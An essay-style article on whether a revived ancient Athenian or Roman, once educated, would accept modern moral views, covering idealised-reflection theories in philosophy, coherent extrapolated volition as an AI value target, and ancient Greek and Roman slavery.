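# Would people from the past accept modern moral views if they were revived and educated?

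## The thought experiment and what it asks

In this thought experiment in ethics, someone from an earlier era comes back to life with memory, character and values intact, learns what humanity has discovered since, and then has to decide what is right. The question is whether they would accept modern moral views. The answer bears on whether changes in moral opinion over the centuries count as progress. Since 2004, writers on artificial intelligence have also used versions of the case to ask whose values a very powerful machine should serve.

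The thought experiment starts with an Athenian citizen of about 400 BC. He is forty, fought in the war that Athens lost to Sparta four years earlier, and sometimes speaks in the assembly. He owns five slaves, two of them from Thrace, and has never thought that he needed to justify owning them. He goes to sleep one night and wakes up today, in good health and with his memory intact. Teachers who speak his Greek are ready to tell him anything he wants to know.

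The case assumes that the revived Athenian is the same man who went to sleep, that his brain is an ordinary healthy adult brain, and that he has plenty of time. If the procedure had given him a new character, his opinions would be no evidence of what the Athenian would think. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, a paper on what goals a very powerful AI should have, imagined putting new knowledge into a person's mind, letting the person think for a year, and then looking at their opinions after fifty years of growing up. The Athenian would need roughly that much time. The case sets aside whether anyone could really revive a man dead for twenty-four centuries, and the old puzzle of whether the man who woke would be the same person.

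He is also an ordinary man. This literature often discusses Plato and Archimedes, but both were very unusual Greeks. Even if the best minds of antiquity would accept modern moral views, an ordinary slaveholder might not.

### Four questions in one

"Would he come round?" can mean several things, and people who argue about it often have different ones in mind:

- Would he say that he agrees with modern moral views?
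- Would he endorse them on reflection?
- Would people from different eras, each given the same chance to learn and think, end up agreeing with one another?
- If they did agree, would it be on the views that people hold now, or on something else?

His stated views are the easiest evidence to get and the least informative. He depends on his hosts for food, shelter and conversation, and he comes from a city where a man's standing rested on knowing what an audience wanted to hear. Within a year he could probably recite the case against slavery, whether or not he believed it. Early disagreement is poor evidence too, because even sincere horror may be only a first impression. Yudkowsky asks the reader to imagine Americans of 1800 seeing America in 2000. The abolitionists might be glad that slavery was gone, but most of them would recoil from interracial marriage, and some might wonder whether abolition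 had been such a good idea if it led there.

A revived person reflectively endorses a value if he accepts it after learning the relevant facts, hearing the arguments and examining his own reasons. He can say he agrees without meeting this standard, either because he is lying or because his teachers have drilled him until he sincerely agrees and can no longer imagine thinking otherwise.

Even if he passes, a Roman slaveholder or a medieval bishop might not reach the same views. All three might think very carefully and settle on views they can live with, but still disagree. Convergence is the happier outcome, in which people who start from different values finish with the same ones after reflection.

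Even if careful thinkers from every age would come to agree, they might not agree with present-day views. The Athenian and a person born in 1990 might both change their minds and reach a view that neither holds now. Yudkowsky thought that people today may be doing things they would one day regard with the horror they now feel at slavery, and he suggested keeping chimpanzees in cages and sending children to school as possible examples.

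### What counts as a modern moral view

"Modern moral views" is a vague phrase, and people today disagree about a great deal. A short test list makes it definite:

- slavery is wrong;
- women have equal standing with men;
- a society should tolerate religious dissent;
- killing people for spectacle is wrong;
- parents may not abandon infants to die.

The list leaves out abortion, taxation, the treatment of farm animals and many other questions on which thoughtful people disagree. If the Athenian rejected one side of such a dispute, he would only be doing what many people do now. The views on the list are widely accepted today, at least as stated principles, but less so in practice. The philosopher Rebecca Newberger Goldstein observes that the world has in many ways yet to fully accept the equal worth of persons (Goldstein, 2015). In the same piece, *What drives moral progress?*, she imagines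 Plato visiting Google's headquarters to catch up on what he has missed.

Different people would struggle with different items. The Athenian has trouble with most of them. He owns slaves, and his wife has no vote and needs a male guardian for any serious legal business. A father in his city may refuse to raise a newborn and have it left outdoors. In 399 BC, about a year after he fell asleep, his fellow citizens put Socrates to death on charges that included failing to recognise the city's gods. But Athens had no gladiators, so he might condemn killing for spectacle without being taught to; that item is included for the Roman. A medieval bishop would already agree about infants and the arena but would disagree about heretics.

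So a revived person could easily accept some items on the list and reject others. He might also accept an item only in a narrower form. Goldstein points out that Plato opposed enslaving Greeks but condoned enslaving "barbarians", meaning everyone else. An Athenian who came to agree that enslaving Greeks is wrong would have changed his view, but he would not have accepted the view on the list, that slavery is wrong whoever the slave is.

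### Values, facts and moral truth

Much of the argument over the Athenian depends on whether he would have to change an ultimate value or an instrumental one. An *ultimate value* is something a person cares about for its own sake, while an *instrumental value* is something a person wants only as a means to something else. Yudkowsky gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside. The diamond is actually in box B. Once Fred learns this, he will drop his request without feeling that he has given anything up, because he never cared about box A itself.

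Perhaps the Athenian wants slaves in the way that Fred wants box A, because their work leaves him free for the assembly and his friends. If so, a washing machine and a salary might serve him just as well. But perhaps he also likes being a master, and would miss it even in a house full of appliances. In that case he values mastery for its own sake, and learning about household technology won't change that. He may not know which description fits him, since most people have never had to find out.

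Factual beliefs differ from moral ones in a similar way. A factual belief is about how things are, and a moral belief is about what is good or how people ought to act. "Thracians cannot govern themselves" is a factual claim, and his teachers can refute it by introducing him to a judge from Bulgaria, which includes much of ancient Thrace. Meeting the judge would not refute the moral claim that it is right to own people who cannot govern themselves. Past defences of slavery mixed both kinds of claim, so correcting the factual errors might defeat the whole defence or might leave an important part of it intact.

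Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them, roughly as claims about the planets are. Anti-realists deny this, and many of them hold that moral claims express people's attitudes or depend on them. Someone on either side can consistently expect the Athenian to change his mind or expect him not to. A realist can believe that slavery is wrong and that this particular man would never see it, just as some people never manage to follow a proof. An anti-realist can expect wide agreement because people have similar minds and want many of the same things. The two sides do differ in how they would interpret the result. For a realist, agreement among careful people from many eras might be evidence about what is right, while an anti-realist would see it as a fact about human psychology, though possibly a very welcome one.

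### A short history of the question

People have long worried about how the past would judge the present, but the debate in its current form began with Yudkowsky's 2004 paper, which proposed coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). Under CEV, a powerful AI would act on the wishes people would share if they knew more and thought longer. In one of the paper's examples, a hunter-gatherer named Fred, who has never heard of artificial intelligence, is asked how to design one. He would need years of schooling, some of it on moral questions he does not yet know how to ask. Yudkowsky wondered whether the present Fred would recognise the people he might become, and thought these possible Freds would probably design different AIs. He also allowed that humanity might want nothing coherent, even after reflection. The proposal was provisional, and he said he might scrap it in 2005.

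Three years later, Yudkowsky's *Archimedes's Chronophone* (2007) imagined a telephone line to Archimedes that carries ways of thinking but garbles conclusions, so a caller cannot simply tell him that slavery is wrong. In 2010, a user called cousin_it took up the argument on LessWrong, an online forum devoted to reasoning and AI. The post, *Two questions about CEV that worry me*, asked what evidence there was, apart from modern values themselves, that the change from Archimedes to a present-day American was progress rather than drift. It drew 141 comments. One commenter objected to the choice of Archimedes, arguing that picking an ancient at random would give horrifying results, while anyone who picked by some standard might as well apply that standard directly.

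By 2022, Rome had become a stock example alongside Archimedes. The AI researcher Nate Soares used it to argue that nobody should make present-day morals permanent (Soares (2022), in *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future*). Readers of that essay disagreed about whether reflection would lead everyone to the same conclusions. One expected a lot of agreement on whether enslaving people is bad, but less on whether chocolate ice cream is better than vanilla.

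In April 2026 Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, asked the question about a living ruler instead of an ancient person. In *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad* (Habryka, 2026), he guessed that the great majority of people, including those usually called evil, would on reflection want a world full of flourishing people. He said he was not arguing from moral realism, and he allowed that humans might diverge radically as they reflected. A reply titled *Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad* followed in May, and the dispute has continued since.

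Evidence about present-day dictators applies only in part to the Athenian, because the two may go wrong for different reasons. A dictator has heard the modern arguments about rights and equality, or easily could, so if he would still go wrong after long reflection, the likely cause is his character. The Athenian has never heard them. He may have been a kind father and a loyal friend who held slaves because everyone he respected did, and if he rejects the views on the test list, the reason might be ignorance or upbringing more than malice.

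### Why the answer matters

One reason for asking the question is that people want to understand their ancestors. Goldstein describes looking back at people who owned slaves and burned heretics, and wondering how even the most moral among them failed to see that this was wrong. If the Athenian would reject slavery once he knew more, then his failure to see the wrong in it came partly from a lack of knowledge or attention. But if he learned everything his teachers know and still wanted his slaves back, that lack would not be enough to explain his disagreement with the present.

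The other reason concerns the future. Soares asks readers who see no harm in making today's values permanent to imagine that the Romans had done so with theirs two thousand years ago. In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky raise the same worry by asking what would have happened if Archimedes had built a long-lasting artificial mind with the moral code of ancient Greece fixed inside it. They then ask what you would want him to do if you could advise him on how to build the machine but could not tell him what he was getting wrong. A machine that changed its morals at random would not help, because most random changes would make no sense. Neither would a grander version of what Greeks already admired. They argue that people today are in roughly the same position relative to later centuries as Archimedes was relative to this one.

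What that comparison implies for people today depends on how the Athenian would respond. Nearly everyone now would say that the Romans would have been wrong to fix their values for all time. If a Roman could have come to agree, given enough knowledge and thought, then he had reason to accept the objection, and the advice to leave room to learn and reflect would have served him well. It might also serve people today. But if he would still have approved of the arena after fifty years of reflection, the objection rests on values that he never shared and never would have. People in a later age could then object to present-day values in the same way, and more reflection now would not be enough to produce agreement with them.

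## What it means to accept a value on reflection

Whether a Roman could have come to agree with present-day morals depends partly on what counts as agreeing. He might agree after a year of reading, after centuries of argument with copies of himself, or after an operation on his brain. Philosophers have tried for a century and a half to say which of these changes would leave him with an opinion worth having. Most of their answers involve improving a person's knowledge and reasoning in some specified way, then looking at what the person wants or approves of. A specified method for doing this is called an *idealisation procedure*.

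In 1874, Henry Sidgwick considered a version of this idea, in which a man's future good is whatever he would desire now if he accurately foresaw the consequences of every course open to him. People often want things by mistake, as Fred did when he asked for the box without the diamond, and they are glad to be corrected. The Athenian might not be glad to be corrected, and the accounts differ on how to interpret that.

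### A notation for reflection

A person starts with values *v* and goes through an idealisation procedure *P*, a set of rules for what the person learns and how. Even strict rules leave some details open, such as the order of the lessons, the choice of teachers and where the person lives during the procedure. A path *p* is one way of settling those details. The person ends up with the values *P*(*v*, *p*).

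Suppose the Athenian starts with the values he held in 400 BC and reflects on them by some procedure. He accepts on reflection that slavery is wrong if he would reach that view by every path the procedure allows. He might accept it under one procedure and not under another. If he would reach it by only some of the paths, there is no single answer to what he would think on reflection.

Three more definitions follow:

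- Two people with starting values *v*₁ and *v*₂ *converge* on a view if it belongs to both *P*(*v*₁, *p*) and *P*(*v*₂, *q*), whichever allowed paths *p* and *q* they take. They converge completely if *P*(*v*₁, *p*) = *P*(*v*₂, *q*) for all such paths.
- Reflection is *path-dependent* for a person if *P*(*v*, *p*) ≠ *P*(*v*, *q*) for some pair of allowed paths.
- A person *rejects a result at v* if, with their starting values still intact, they would look at *P*(*v*, *p*) and the steps that led there and judge that something had gone wrong on the way.

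Complete convergence rules out path dependence. If every path open to the Athenian leads to the same values as every path open to a modern Londoner, then all of the Athenian's own paths must lead to the same values. The absence of path dependence does not guarantee convergence, because the Athenian's paths could all lead to one set of values and the Londoner's to another. Convergence also does not guarantee that anyone would welcome the result beforehand. The Athenian and the Londoner could be heading for the same values, and both could be repelled by them today.

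An undated draft essay, *Should we expect moral convergence?*, applies similar terms to whole civilisations. It distinguishes between outcomes that are basically random and outcomes that someone could predict from early conditions. The distinction also matters for an individual like the Athenian, because his teachers could only allow for effects they could predict. If reading Homer before Darwin reliably made him more warlike, they could allow for that, but they couldn't allow for a result that depended on the weather.

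### Five accounts from philosophy

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls described a method he called *reflective equilibrium*. A person begins with the moral judgments they hold most confidently and looks for principles that account for them. When a principle and a judgment conflict, the person revises one of the two, and continues until the principles and judgments fit together. In the "wide" version, which Norman Daniels developed in 1979, they must also fit with the person's scientific and philosophical beliefs.

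By 400 BC, Athens had banned enslaving citizens for debt for almost two hundred years, and the Athenian would think it monstrous to bring the practice back. Asked why, he might answer that nobody fit to govern himself should be another man's property. After meeting the judge from Bulgaria, he could keep this principle and condemn the enslavement of Thracians, or keep his slaves and narrow the principle to protect only citizens. Either change would make his principle agree with his judgments about particular cases, as the method of reflective equilibrium requires. The philosopher Paul Thagard criticised this method partly because people can settle into a stable set of norms that is still a poor one. Rawls did not require different people to arrive at the same principles, and he set aside the question of whether they would.

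In 1952, Roderick Firth proposed that to call an act wrong is to say that any *ideal observer* would disapprove of it. This observer knows every non-moral fact, can vividly imagine all of them, has no personal stake or special attachments, is consistent, and is otherwise a normal human being. The Athenian's own values, such as loyalty to his city and household, would not influence the verdict. The verdict gives him a standard for judging himself, but it does not predict what he would accept, and he could learn it without caring. Firth's account needs all ideal observers to agree, since a single dissenter would make the claim that an act is wrong false. Richard Brandt soon objected that two ideal observers might still react differently.

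Brandt's own proposal, which he called *cognitive psychotherapy* in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), stays much closer to the individual. A person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible, at the moments when they bear on a desire. Nobody praises or scolds the person, offers rewards, or uses moral language. Brandt counts a desire as rational if it survives this.

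Whenever the Athenian enjoyed being obeyed, a therapist of this kind would have him picture what the two Thracians lost when traders took them from home, and what they say about him when he is out of the room. She would never tell him that slavery is wrong. If his pleasure in mastery came from false beliefs about Thracians, it might fade the way a phobia does. If it did not fade, Brandt would have to call it a rational desire, and he did not require everyone to have the same ones.

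In 1986, Peter Railton asked what a fully informed version of a person would want the ordinary version to want, rather than what the informed version would want for itself. For example, someone who wants to see a film has good reason to look up when it starts. A fully informed version of that person already knows the time and has no wish to look it up, but would want the ordinary person to do so. Connie Rosati, a critic of such theories, later called them *ideal adviser* theories.

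The Athenian's adviser would be himself, fully informed and free of errors in reasoning. This adviser would consider what was good for the man with five slaves, and owning slaves may have been quite good for that man. Railton therefore gave a separate account of moral rightness, on which an act is right if it would be rational from a point of view that counts everyone's interests equally. Slavery has to be judged by this second account. Advisers to different people can recommend different things, so Railton's account of a person's good does not require them to agree.

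In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith argued that what a person has reason to do is what their fully rational self would want them to do. That self has no relevant false beliefs, has all the relevant true ones, and has worked its desires into a coherent, well-supported whole. Smith added that claims about reasons are true only if all fully rational creatures would converge in what they want. *Should we expect moral convergence?* quotes him as seeing ground for "some confidence" that they would.

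For Smith, convergence is part of what it means to have a reason. If a fully rational Athenian and a fully rational Londoner still disagreed about slavery, he would have to conclude that neither had a reason of the kind they were arguing about, rather than that one had missed the other's reasons. Other philosophers idealise without requiring convergence. According to the same draft, David Sobel thinks convergence unlikely but still ties value to a person's idealised attitudes, and David Lewis saw the attraction of avoiding relativism but left open whether anyone could. Sharon Street's examples of perfectly coherent people with appalling aims raise the separate question of whether Smith's confidence in convergence is justified.

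### Extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition belongs with the adviser theories, although he wanted it for a practical purpose. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later encyclopaedia entry on the proposal, lists three ways to extrapolate a person: they know more, consider more arguments, and understand themselves better, with some gain in self-control. Yudkowsky's 2004 paper also says that people should have "grown up farther together".

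An example from that paper shows how self-understanding can change what a person endorses. Fred plans to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people, but this is a rationalisation of his hatred for Steve. Fred also believes that hatred is never a good enough reason to kill, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve is not part of Fred's volition, because a Fred with less hatred would be horrified at the plan. The Athenian may be in a similar position. He might say that he keeps the Thracians because they could not manage alone. If he discovered that he mainly liked giving orders, and if he also admired men who master their appetites, he would be falling short of an ideal he already held, and no teacher would have to supply a new one.

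The condition about growing up together means the extrapolation must model how people would develop among others, not alone. People change by arguing with one another, and Yudkowsky wanted to include the social pressures that make them kinder. The Athenian's company therefore matters a great deal. Fifty years among other revived slaveholders could change him differently from fifty years among the descendants of slaves, and the condition does not specify which company he should keep.

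Yudkowsky also named three problems an extrapolation can have. *Spread* is how unpredictable the result is. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when someone would refuse a banana if offered one but complain if not offered one. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. At short distance, the person would readily agree once they heard it explained. At medium distance, they would need long education and argument before the conclusion seemed obvious, and at long distance they would find it incomprehensible. The equal standing of women is probably at medium distance from the Athenian, if he can reach it at all.

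Distance affects what other people may do in Fred's name. Yudkowsky thought that in ordinary life, if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his answer should be taken as final, and a politician who overrules him should not claim to be carrying out his wishes. A machine with a detailed model of Fred's mind might go further, but Yudkowsky wanted even that machine to be much more willing to prevent things than to bring them about when the reasons were far beyond present understanding.

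CEV acts only on wishes that people would share, and it leaves matters open where their extrapolated wishes differ. In the Arbital entry's example, nearly everyone might want a machine not to turn them into paperclips but still disagree about pizza toppings. The strength and clarity of a preference count as well as the number of people who hold it. In Yudkowsky's example, a strong and clear preference held by 10 percent of humanity might cancel a weak and muddled one held by 60 percent.

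Extrapolating one person's values does not require agreement with anyone else. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* uses the idea to define "right". On this account, when someone asks what is right, they are asking what their mind as it is at that moment would want if it were extrapolated. Changing the mind afterwards does not change the answer. If a pill made you want to murder children, murdering them would still be wrong, and you would have stopped wanting to do what is right. By the same reasoning, teachers who drugged the Athenian into hating slavery would not have made slavery wrong in his sense of the word. If it was wrong in that sense, it was already wrong in 400 BC, because his mind as it was then, if extrapolated, would have rejected it.

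### Human nature or this particular man

Some people who discuss CEV think it starts from human nature, meaning the needs and dispositions that all humans share. Others think it starts from each person's actual mind, including everything their upbringing put there.

The choice of input changes what we should expect of an ancient Greek. If the input is human nature, the Athenian and the Londoner start from nearly the same *v*, because twenty-four centuries is a short time in the history of a species, and they will agree almost by construction. If the input is the whole person, it also includes the Athenian's pride in mastery and his admiration for a good death in battle, which reflection may or may not remove.

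In the Arbital entry on CEV, Greeks who build such a machine are horrified that its output contains no glorious deaths in combat. Their extrapolated wishes no longer include the old ideal, and the Greeks reject the result at *v*. Other writers on CEV suppose that the Greeks might still want to die gloriously after reflecting.

An intermediate position is that people may share a basic way of making decisions, while genes, culture and the accidents of a life fill in the details. Language is similar in that all children are born able to learn one, but each learns a particular one. Reflection would then lead the Athenian to agree with the Londoner on whatever the shared part settles, but he might keep his Greek views on everything else.

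Yudkowsky's 2004 paper favours individual input. It describes a model of each person's mind, in as much detail as the task requires. Many personal details might turn out not to matter, because they would make the result less predictable or fail to match anyone else's. On that reading, the extrapolation would show how much of the result depends on human nature. The thought experiment has to work the same way. It stipulates that the Athenian wakes with his values intact, and removing the distinctively Greek ones first would assume the answer.

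The Athenians of 400 BC would have no direct say in CEV. The Arbital entry restricts the input to people now alive, because that is a simple boundary that includes everyone in the present political process. A revived Athenian would be included, since he would be alive. The living could still decide, on reflection, to give the dead a voice, and the entry mentions the physicist Leo Szilard as someone they might want to include. One reader objected that the boundary is not so obvious, since someone could as easily argue for giving equal weight to every human who has ever lived.

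### Whether one mind can know all the lives

A fully informed Athenian would have to know what it is like both to own a slave and to be one. He might also need to know the life of a wife who rarely leaves the house and of a monk who owns nothing. Rosati and Sobel argued in the mid-1990s that no one could take in all these lives and still compare them.

Norlin (1995), in a review of Rosati's *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, illustrates her argument with a choice between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness. A person can taste liquorice ice cream and still enjoy peach, but to appreciate the obtuse life fully, they must lack the feelings that make the sympathetic life worth living. An adviser who could appreciate both lives would be so changeable that it had no character of its own from which to prefer either. The example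 fits a slaveholder well, because enjoying mastery over people may depend on noticing little about them.

Rosati also asked why anyone should obey such an adviser. An adviser who feels for everyone may want things that the original person doesn't care about. In Norlin's comparison, someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary version of himself is obsessed with it.

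Defenders have answered both points. Norlin observes that Rosati does not prove such an adviser impossible, and that her arguments apply only if full information means everything there is to know. If it means everything this person can know, the account may survive. Beaulieu defends the adviser's authority in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* by treating a person's ideals as part of what already motivates them. An ideal of becoming kinder can then give the kinder adviser authority for the person now. Rosati also gives five arguments for the premise that something can be good for a person only if that person can care about it, and Sarch (2010) argues that all five fail.

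Norlin's suggestion fits the revived Athenian, who has fifty years and an ordinary brain. But what a man can know depends on what he is like. If he has too little sympathy to learn how slavery felt to the Thracians, then under this version of the account he doesn't have to learn it, even though it may be what he most needs to know.

Sobel examined how an adviser might acquire the experience. He thought that some lives can only be judged by living them, and that living one can make it impossible to live the next with an open mind. The most plausible method would then be to live each life in turn, forgetting each one before starting the next, and to recover all the memories at the end. Sobel objected that suddenly remembering a life from a very different point of view may be unlike having lived it, and that the process might drive the adviser mad. Stipulating that the adviser stays sane may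 not help, since perhaps any adviser similar enough to the Athenian to speak for him would break down.

He raised two further problems. The ideal Athenian at forty and the ideal Athenian at sixty may give different advice, and there is no obvious way to choose between them. And a man who has experienced perfection might see his ordinary life as people see life after severe brain damage, and conclude that he would be better off dead than living it.

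In 2013, Luke Muehlhauser and a co-author who posts as crazy88 proposed a parliament in reply, adapting an idea of Nick Bostrom's. They would simulate many versions of the person, extrapolated from different moments in life and along different paths, which would vote and trade with one another. No member has to live every life, so none needs amnesia, and voting combines their competing voices into one decision. They concede that the "better off dead" objection may keep its force, that no member could compare all the lives, and that if most paths ended in insanity, a parliament chosen at random would produce "a vote by the mad". But they point out that an AI designer needs only a good estimate of what a person values, while a philosopher defining value needs an answer that holds in every case. To address the "better off dead" problem, a reader of the Arbital entry suggested giving the better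 self only the knowledge and skills that the original could have acquired with enough time. Such a self would see the original as misinformed and would know how he could improve.

A parliament of a hundred versions of one Athenian, each educated differently, would show whether his moral views depended on how he was educated. If seventy of them condemned slavery, his teachers would know that his view of slavery did. They would still have to decide for him whether seventy was enough to count as his accepting that slavery is wrong.

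### How to present the facts

Brandt wanted the facts to be vivid. J. David Velleman objected in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (1988) that the same facts can be represented in many ways that move people differently, and that the facts don't determine which way is correct. The Athenian could learn about a slave market from a table of prices, a lecture on the Black Sea trade, or the story of a girl whom a dealer sold away from her mother. All three could be accurate and vivid, yet each might leave him with different desires.

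His teachers could show him every version, but they would have to choose an order, and the earlier versions would change him before he heard the later ones. The choice of presentation would therefore be part of the path *p*. It is better to credit him only with the values he would reach whatever the presentation, as the definition of reflective endorsement above does. This stops a clever storyteller from determining which values count as his, but it may leave very little that counts as his considered opinion.

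### Who chooses the procedure

So far the procedure *P* has been taken as given, but someone has to choose it. *On the limits of idealized values* (Carlsmith, 2021) examines the view that what is valuable for a person is simply whatever their idealised self would value. On this view, there is no fact about what is valuable until the procedure has produced its answer, so nobody can choose a procedure by checking whether its answers are correct, as they could check a clock against the actual time. Carlsmith considers three other ways of choosing one.

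Perhaps some procedure for reflecting on values has a special status regardless of what anyone thinks of it. The best candidate is reflection with full information, but a being that knew everything would be very strange. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, whose ideal world consists of patterns of light bouncing off tiny machines. This version can explain the appeal only by comparing it to abstract jazz. The ordinary Carlsmith would prefer a world of happy puppies, and he can't tell whether his enhanced self has discovered something precious or gone badly wrong. Even with complete knowledge of the facts, the enhanced self might not know how to settle conflicts among the things he wanted for their own sake, because the facts alone would not settle them.

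Reflection could instead follow the procedure that the person already trusts. But people are often torn about how to make up their minds, and this approach would put their present views about how to do so beyond criticism. The Athenian might trust the oracle at Delphi and the opinion of older men of good family. If his teachers limited him to those sources, he might never hear the case against slavery from anyone who had been a slave.

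The remaining option is to use the procedure that he would choose if he were already idealised, but then we first need to know how to idealise him. Carlsmith compares this to saying that the best voting procedure is the one that the best voting procedure would select. Requiring him to approve of the procedure afterwards does not help much, because someone brainwashed into wanting only paperclips will probably be glad of it. More generally, whoever holds the values *P*(*v*, *p*) will usually approve of *P*, whatever *P* was.

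More checking does not solve the problem either. Suppose ten copies of a person think for a thousand years, and another ten copies review each step. Carlsmith asks why not use a hundred copies, or a billion years, and sees no natural place to stop.

He considers a modest reply, which is to accept some vagueness. Even if his possible idealised selves disagree about a great deal, hardly any of them want to spend their lives eating bricks or torturing cats, so doing either would still be a mistake for him. We can assess each modern moral view on the test list in the same way. Different reasonable procedures might lead the Athenian to different views on how he should run a household and still all lead him to stop leaving infants outdoors.

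Carlsmith himself concludes that hypothetical selves are only advisers. When a friend was distressed that his ideal self might resemble Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, Carlsmith replied that the friend could refuse to follow that self. The Athenian could also refuse. If his teachers showed him a reliable forecast that he would condemn slavery after fifty years of study, he would learn a fact about himself, but he would still have to decide what to do about it.

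A cautious procedure would change the Athenian's values in small steps, taking each step only if he approved of it at that stage. He might agree to stop beating his slaves, later to free them, later still to sit on a jury with them, and finally to let their daughters vote. But even if he approved of every step, the man he was at the start might reject the final values outright. Yudkowsky asked whether the past should have a veto over the future, and thought that something in even the best future was bound to horrify people today. If the Athenian's original self has such a veto, hardly any large moral change can count as his own, but without it a patient manipulator might lead him almost anywhere through small enough steps.

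## Where past and modern morals disagree: facts, scope of concern or ultimate values

The Athenian might keep slaves because he is wrong about Thracians, or because he values being a master for its own sake. People from the past might also disagree with modern moral views for other reasons.

### Four possible reasons

A moral disagreement between eras can have at least four sources, and each has a question that helps to detect it:

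- A factual error: would he still approve of the practice if he had true beliefs about what it does and whom it affects?
- A narrow scope of concern: does he already object to the same treatment when it happens to people he counts?
- A lack of alternatives: would he still approve if he knew a workable way of living without it?
- A different ultimate value: would he still approve after learning the facts, seeing the alternative and taking everyone affected into account?

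Of these three kinds of disagreement, only a difference in ultimate values resists education by facts alone. Facts can correct a mistaken belief, such as the belief that a city can't run without slaves. They can also widen someone's concern if he excludes people because he has false beliefs about them or has never talked to one. But an Athenian may exclude Thracians on principle, holding that their suffering is not his concern however clever they turn out to be, and that kind of exclusion is itself an ultimate value.

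Most real disagreements combine differences in facts, scope of concern and ultimate values, and people's stated reasons are not always their real ones. If the Athenian drops a refuted argument for slavery and immediately finds another, the arguments were probably not why he kept slaves. Other useful evidence includes what critics in his own time said, since they had roughly the same facts, and how people like him reacted when slavery threatened their own families.

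### Slavery in Greece

Aristotle's *Politics*, written about fifty years after the Athenian fell asleep, contains the fullest surviving ancient defence of slavery. Aristotle argued that some people are slaves by nature because they can follow reasoning but have none of their own, and that a master's rule is good for them, as human rule is good for tame animals. This is largely a factual claim, and he had trouble making it fit what he saw. He thought nature meant to give slaves strong bodies and free men upright ones, but admitted that the opposite often happens. He also conceded that critics had a point about prisoners of war, who might not deserve to be slaves.

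Correcting Aristotle about Thracians would not refute his whole view of slavery. According to Church Life Journal's *Aristotle's Irredeemable Ableism*, the natural slave is someone who cannot deliberate about anything beyond what bodily appetite suggests. If so, the example of the judge from Bulgaria shows only that the masters had enslaved the wrong people. Aristotle could free every Thracian and still think it right to own a person with a severe intellectual disability. To accept the view on the test list, he would also have to give up the principle that people who cannot deliberate may be owned.

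People disagree about how Aristotle came to make the mistake. The philosopher Agnes Callard, in *Should We Cancel Aristotle*, thinks he based his ethics on observation and so built the slavery he saw around him into his theory. If so, he might be one of the easier ancients to teach, because he would now have a different world to observe. El Nabolsy (2019), in *Aristotle on Natural Slavery*, argues that the theory is ideology in a Marxist sense and makes no sense apart from Aristotle's social and economic position. Revival would change that position too, but he might keep the opinions of his former class.

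Aristotle was replying to people who already thought slavery unjust. He reports their argument that the difference between slave and free exists only by law, so a master's rule interferes with nature. The orator Alcidamas declared around 370 BC that God had left everyone free and nature had made no one a slave. In a line that ancient writers credited to the comic poet Philemon, a slave is made of the same flesh as anyone else. None of these critics needed facts that the Athenian lacked. But Alcidamas was defending the Messenians, Greeks whom Sparta had held as serfs, and he may not have had non-Greeks such as Thracians in mind.

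Aristotle defended slavery as just, but Bernard Williams argued in *Shame and Necessity* (1993) that most Greeks accepted it only as necessary. People who think prisons are just think that a guilty prisoner has no real grounds for complaint, whereas the Greeks saw capture as a disaster that could happen to anyone and that any sensible person would complain about. In the *Iliad*, Hector's greatest fear about the fall of Troy is that some Greek will lead his wife away to work at another woman's loom. Williams thought the Greeks rarely discussed whether slavery was just because they could not imagine their way of life without it. He also thought that once somebody raised the question, ideas the Greeks already had were enough to condemn slavery.

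If Williams is right, the ordinary Athenian lacks an alternative to slavery, and the modern world has many. Aristotle imagined one when he wrote that masters would not need slaves if shuttles could weave by themselves. A revived Athenian could soon see machines doing this in a textile factory.

He had also seen more alternatives in his own city than he might admit. When he was in his thirties, the Athenians were finishing the Erechtheum, a temple on the Acropolis. The building accounts give the status of 86 workmen, of whom 24 were citizens, 42 resident foreigners and 20 slaves. Those on a daily wage all earned the same. The accounts show that free men would do skilled work for pay, but not whether they would have worked in the silver mines.

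The Athenian may find it harder to rethink his wife's position than slavery. Williams pointed out that Greek men saw being a slave as bad luck but did not usually think the same of being a woman. They believed nature had assigned women their role, and Aristotle thought the point needed hardly any argument. There were exceptions, such as Plato's argument that nobody should bar women from ruling merely for being women, and the long, bitter speech about marriage that Euripides gave his Medea. But the Athenian would first have to learn that his wife's position was not a fact of nature, whereas he already knows what is wrong with being a slave.

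### Slavery in Rome

Ignorance of what slaves went through does not easily explain Roman slavery. Romans often freed slaves, and a citizen's former slave usually became a citizen too. In AD 56, the Senate debated whether to let former owners re-enslave ungrateful freedmen. According to the historian Tacitus, opponents replied that most knights and many senators were descended from slaves. They may have exaggerated to support their case, but they expected senators to find the claim believable.

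Some freedmen came to own huge numbers of slaves. Pliny the Elder records that one of them, Gaius Caecilius Isidorus, left 4,116 slaves in his will in 8 BC. Isidorus knew from experience what it was like to be a slave. He could presumably have hated it without objecting to slavery, just as people can dread going to prison without objecting to prisons.

Educated Romans did not generally share Aristotle's theory either. The jurist Florentinus defined slavery as an institution of the law common to all nations that, contrary to nature, makes one person the property of another, though he did not conclude that anyone should abolish it. Seneca told slaveholders that their slaves were human beings and fit company at dinner, but he denied encouraging slaves to overthrow their masters.

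In AD 61, a slave murdered Rome's city prefect, and by custom all of the roughly four hundred slaves in his household had to die with him. A crowd gathered to protect them, and some senators objected. The senator Gaius Cassius replied that every great deterrent involves some injustice to individuals, and that the public benefit makes up for it. The executions went ahead, with soldiers lining the route. Cassius did not claim that the four hundred were guilty. He took slavery for granted and thought that masters could not live safely among so many slaves unless they kept them in fear.

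Teachers should therefore spend less time telling Isidorus about the suffering of slaves and more time showing him how a large economy pays its workers. He might then agree that slavery had been a bad solution to a real problem. But he might also say that fortune makes some people slaves and others masters, that he had risen from slave to master himself, and that this was a perfectly good way to run a world, which no fact about wages would refute.

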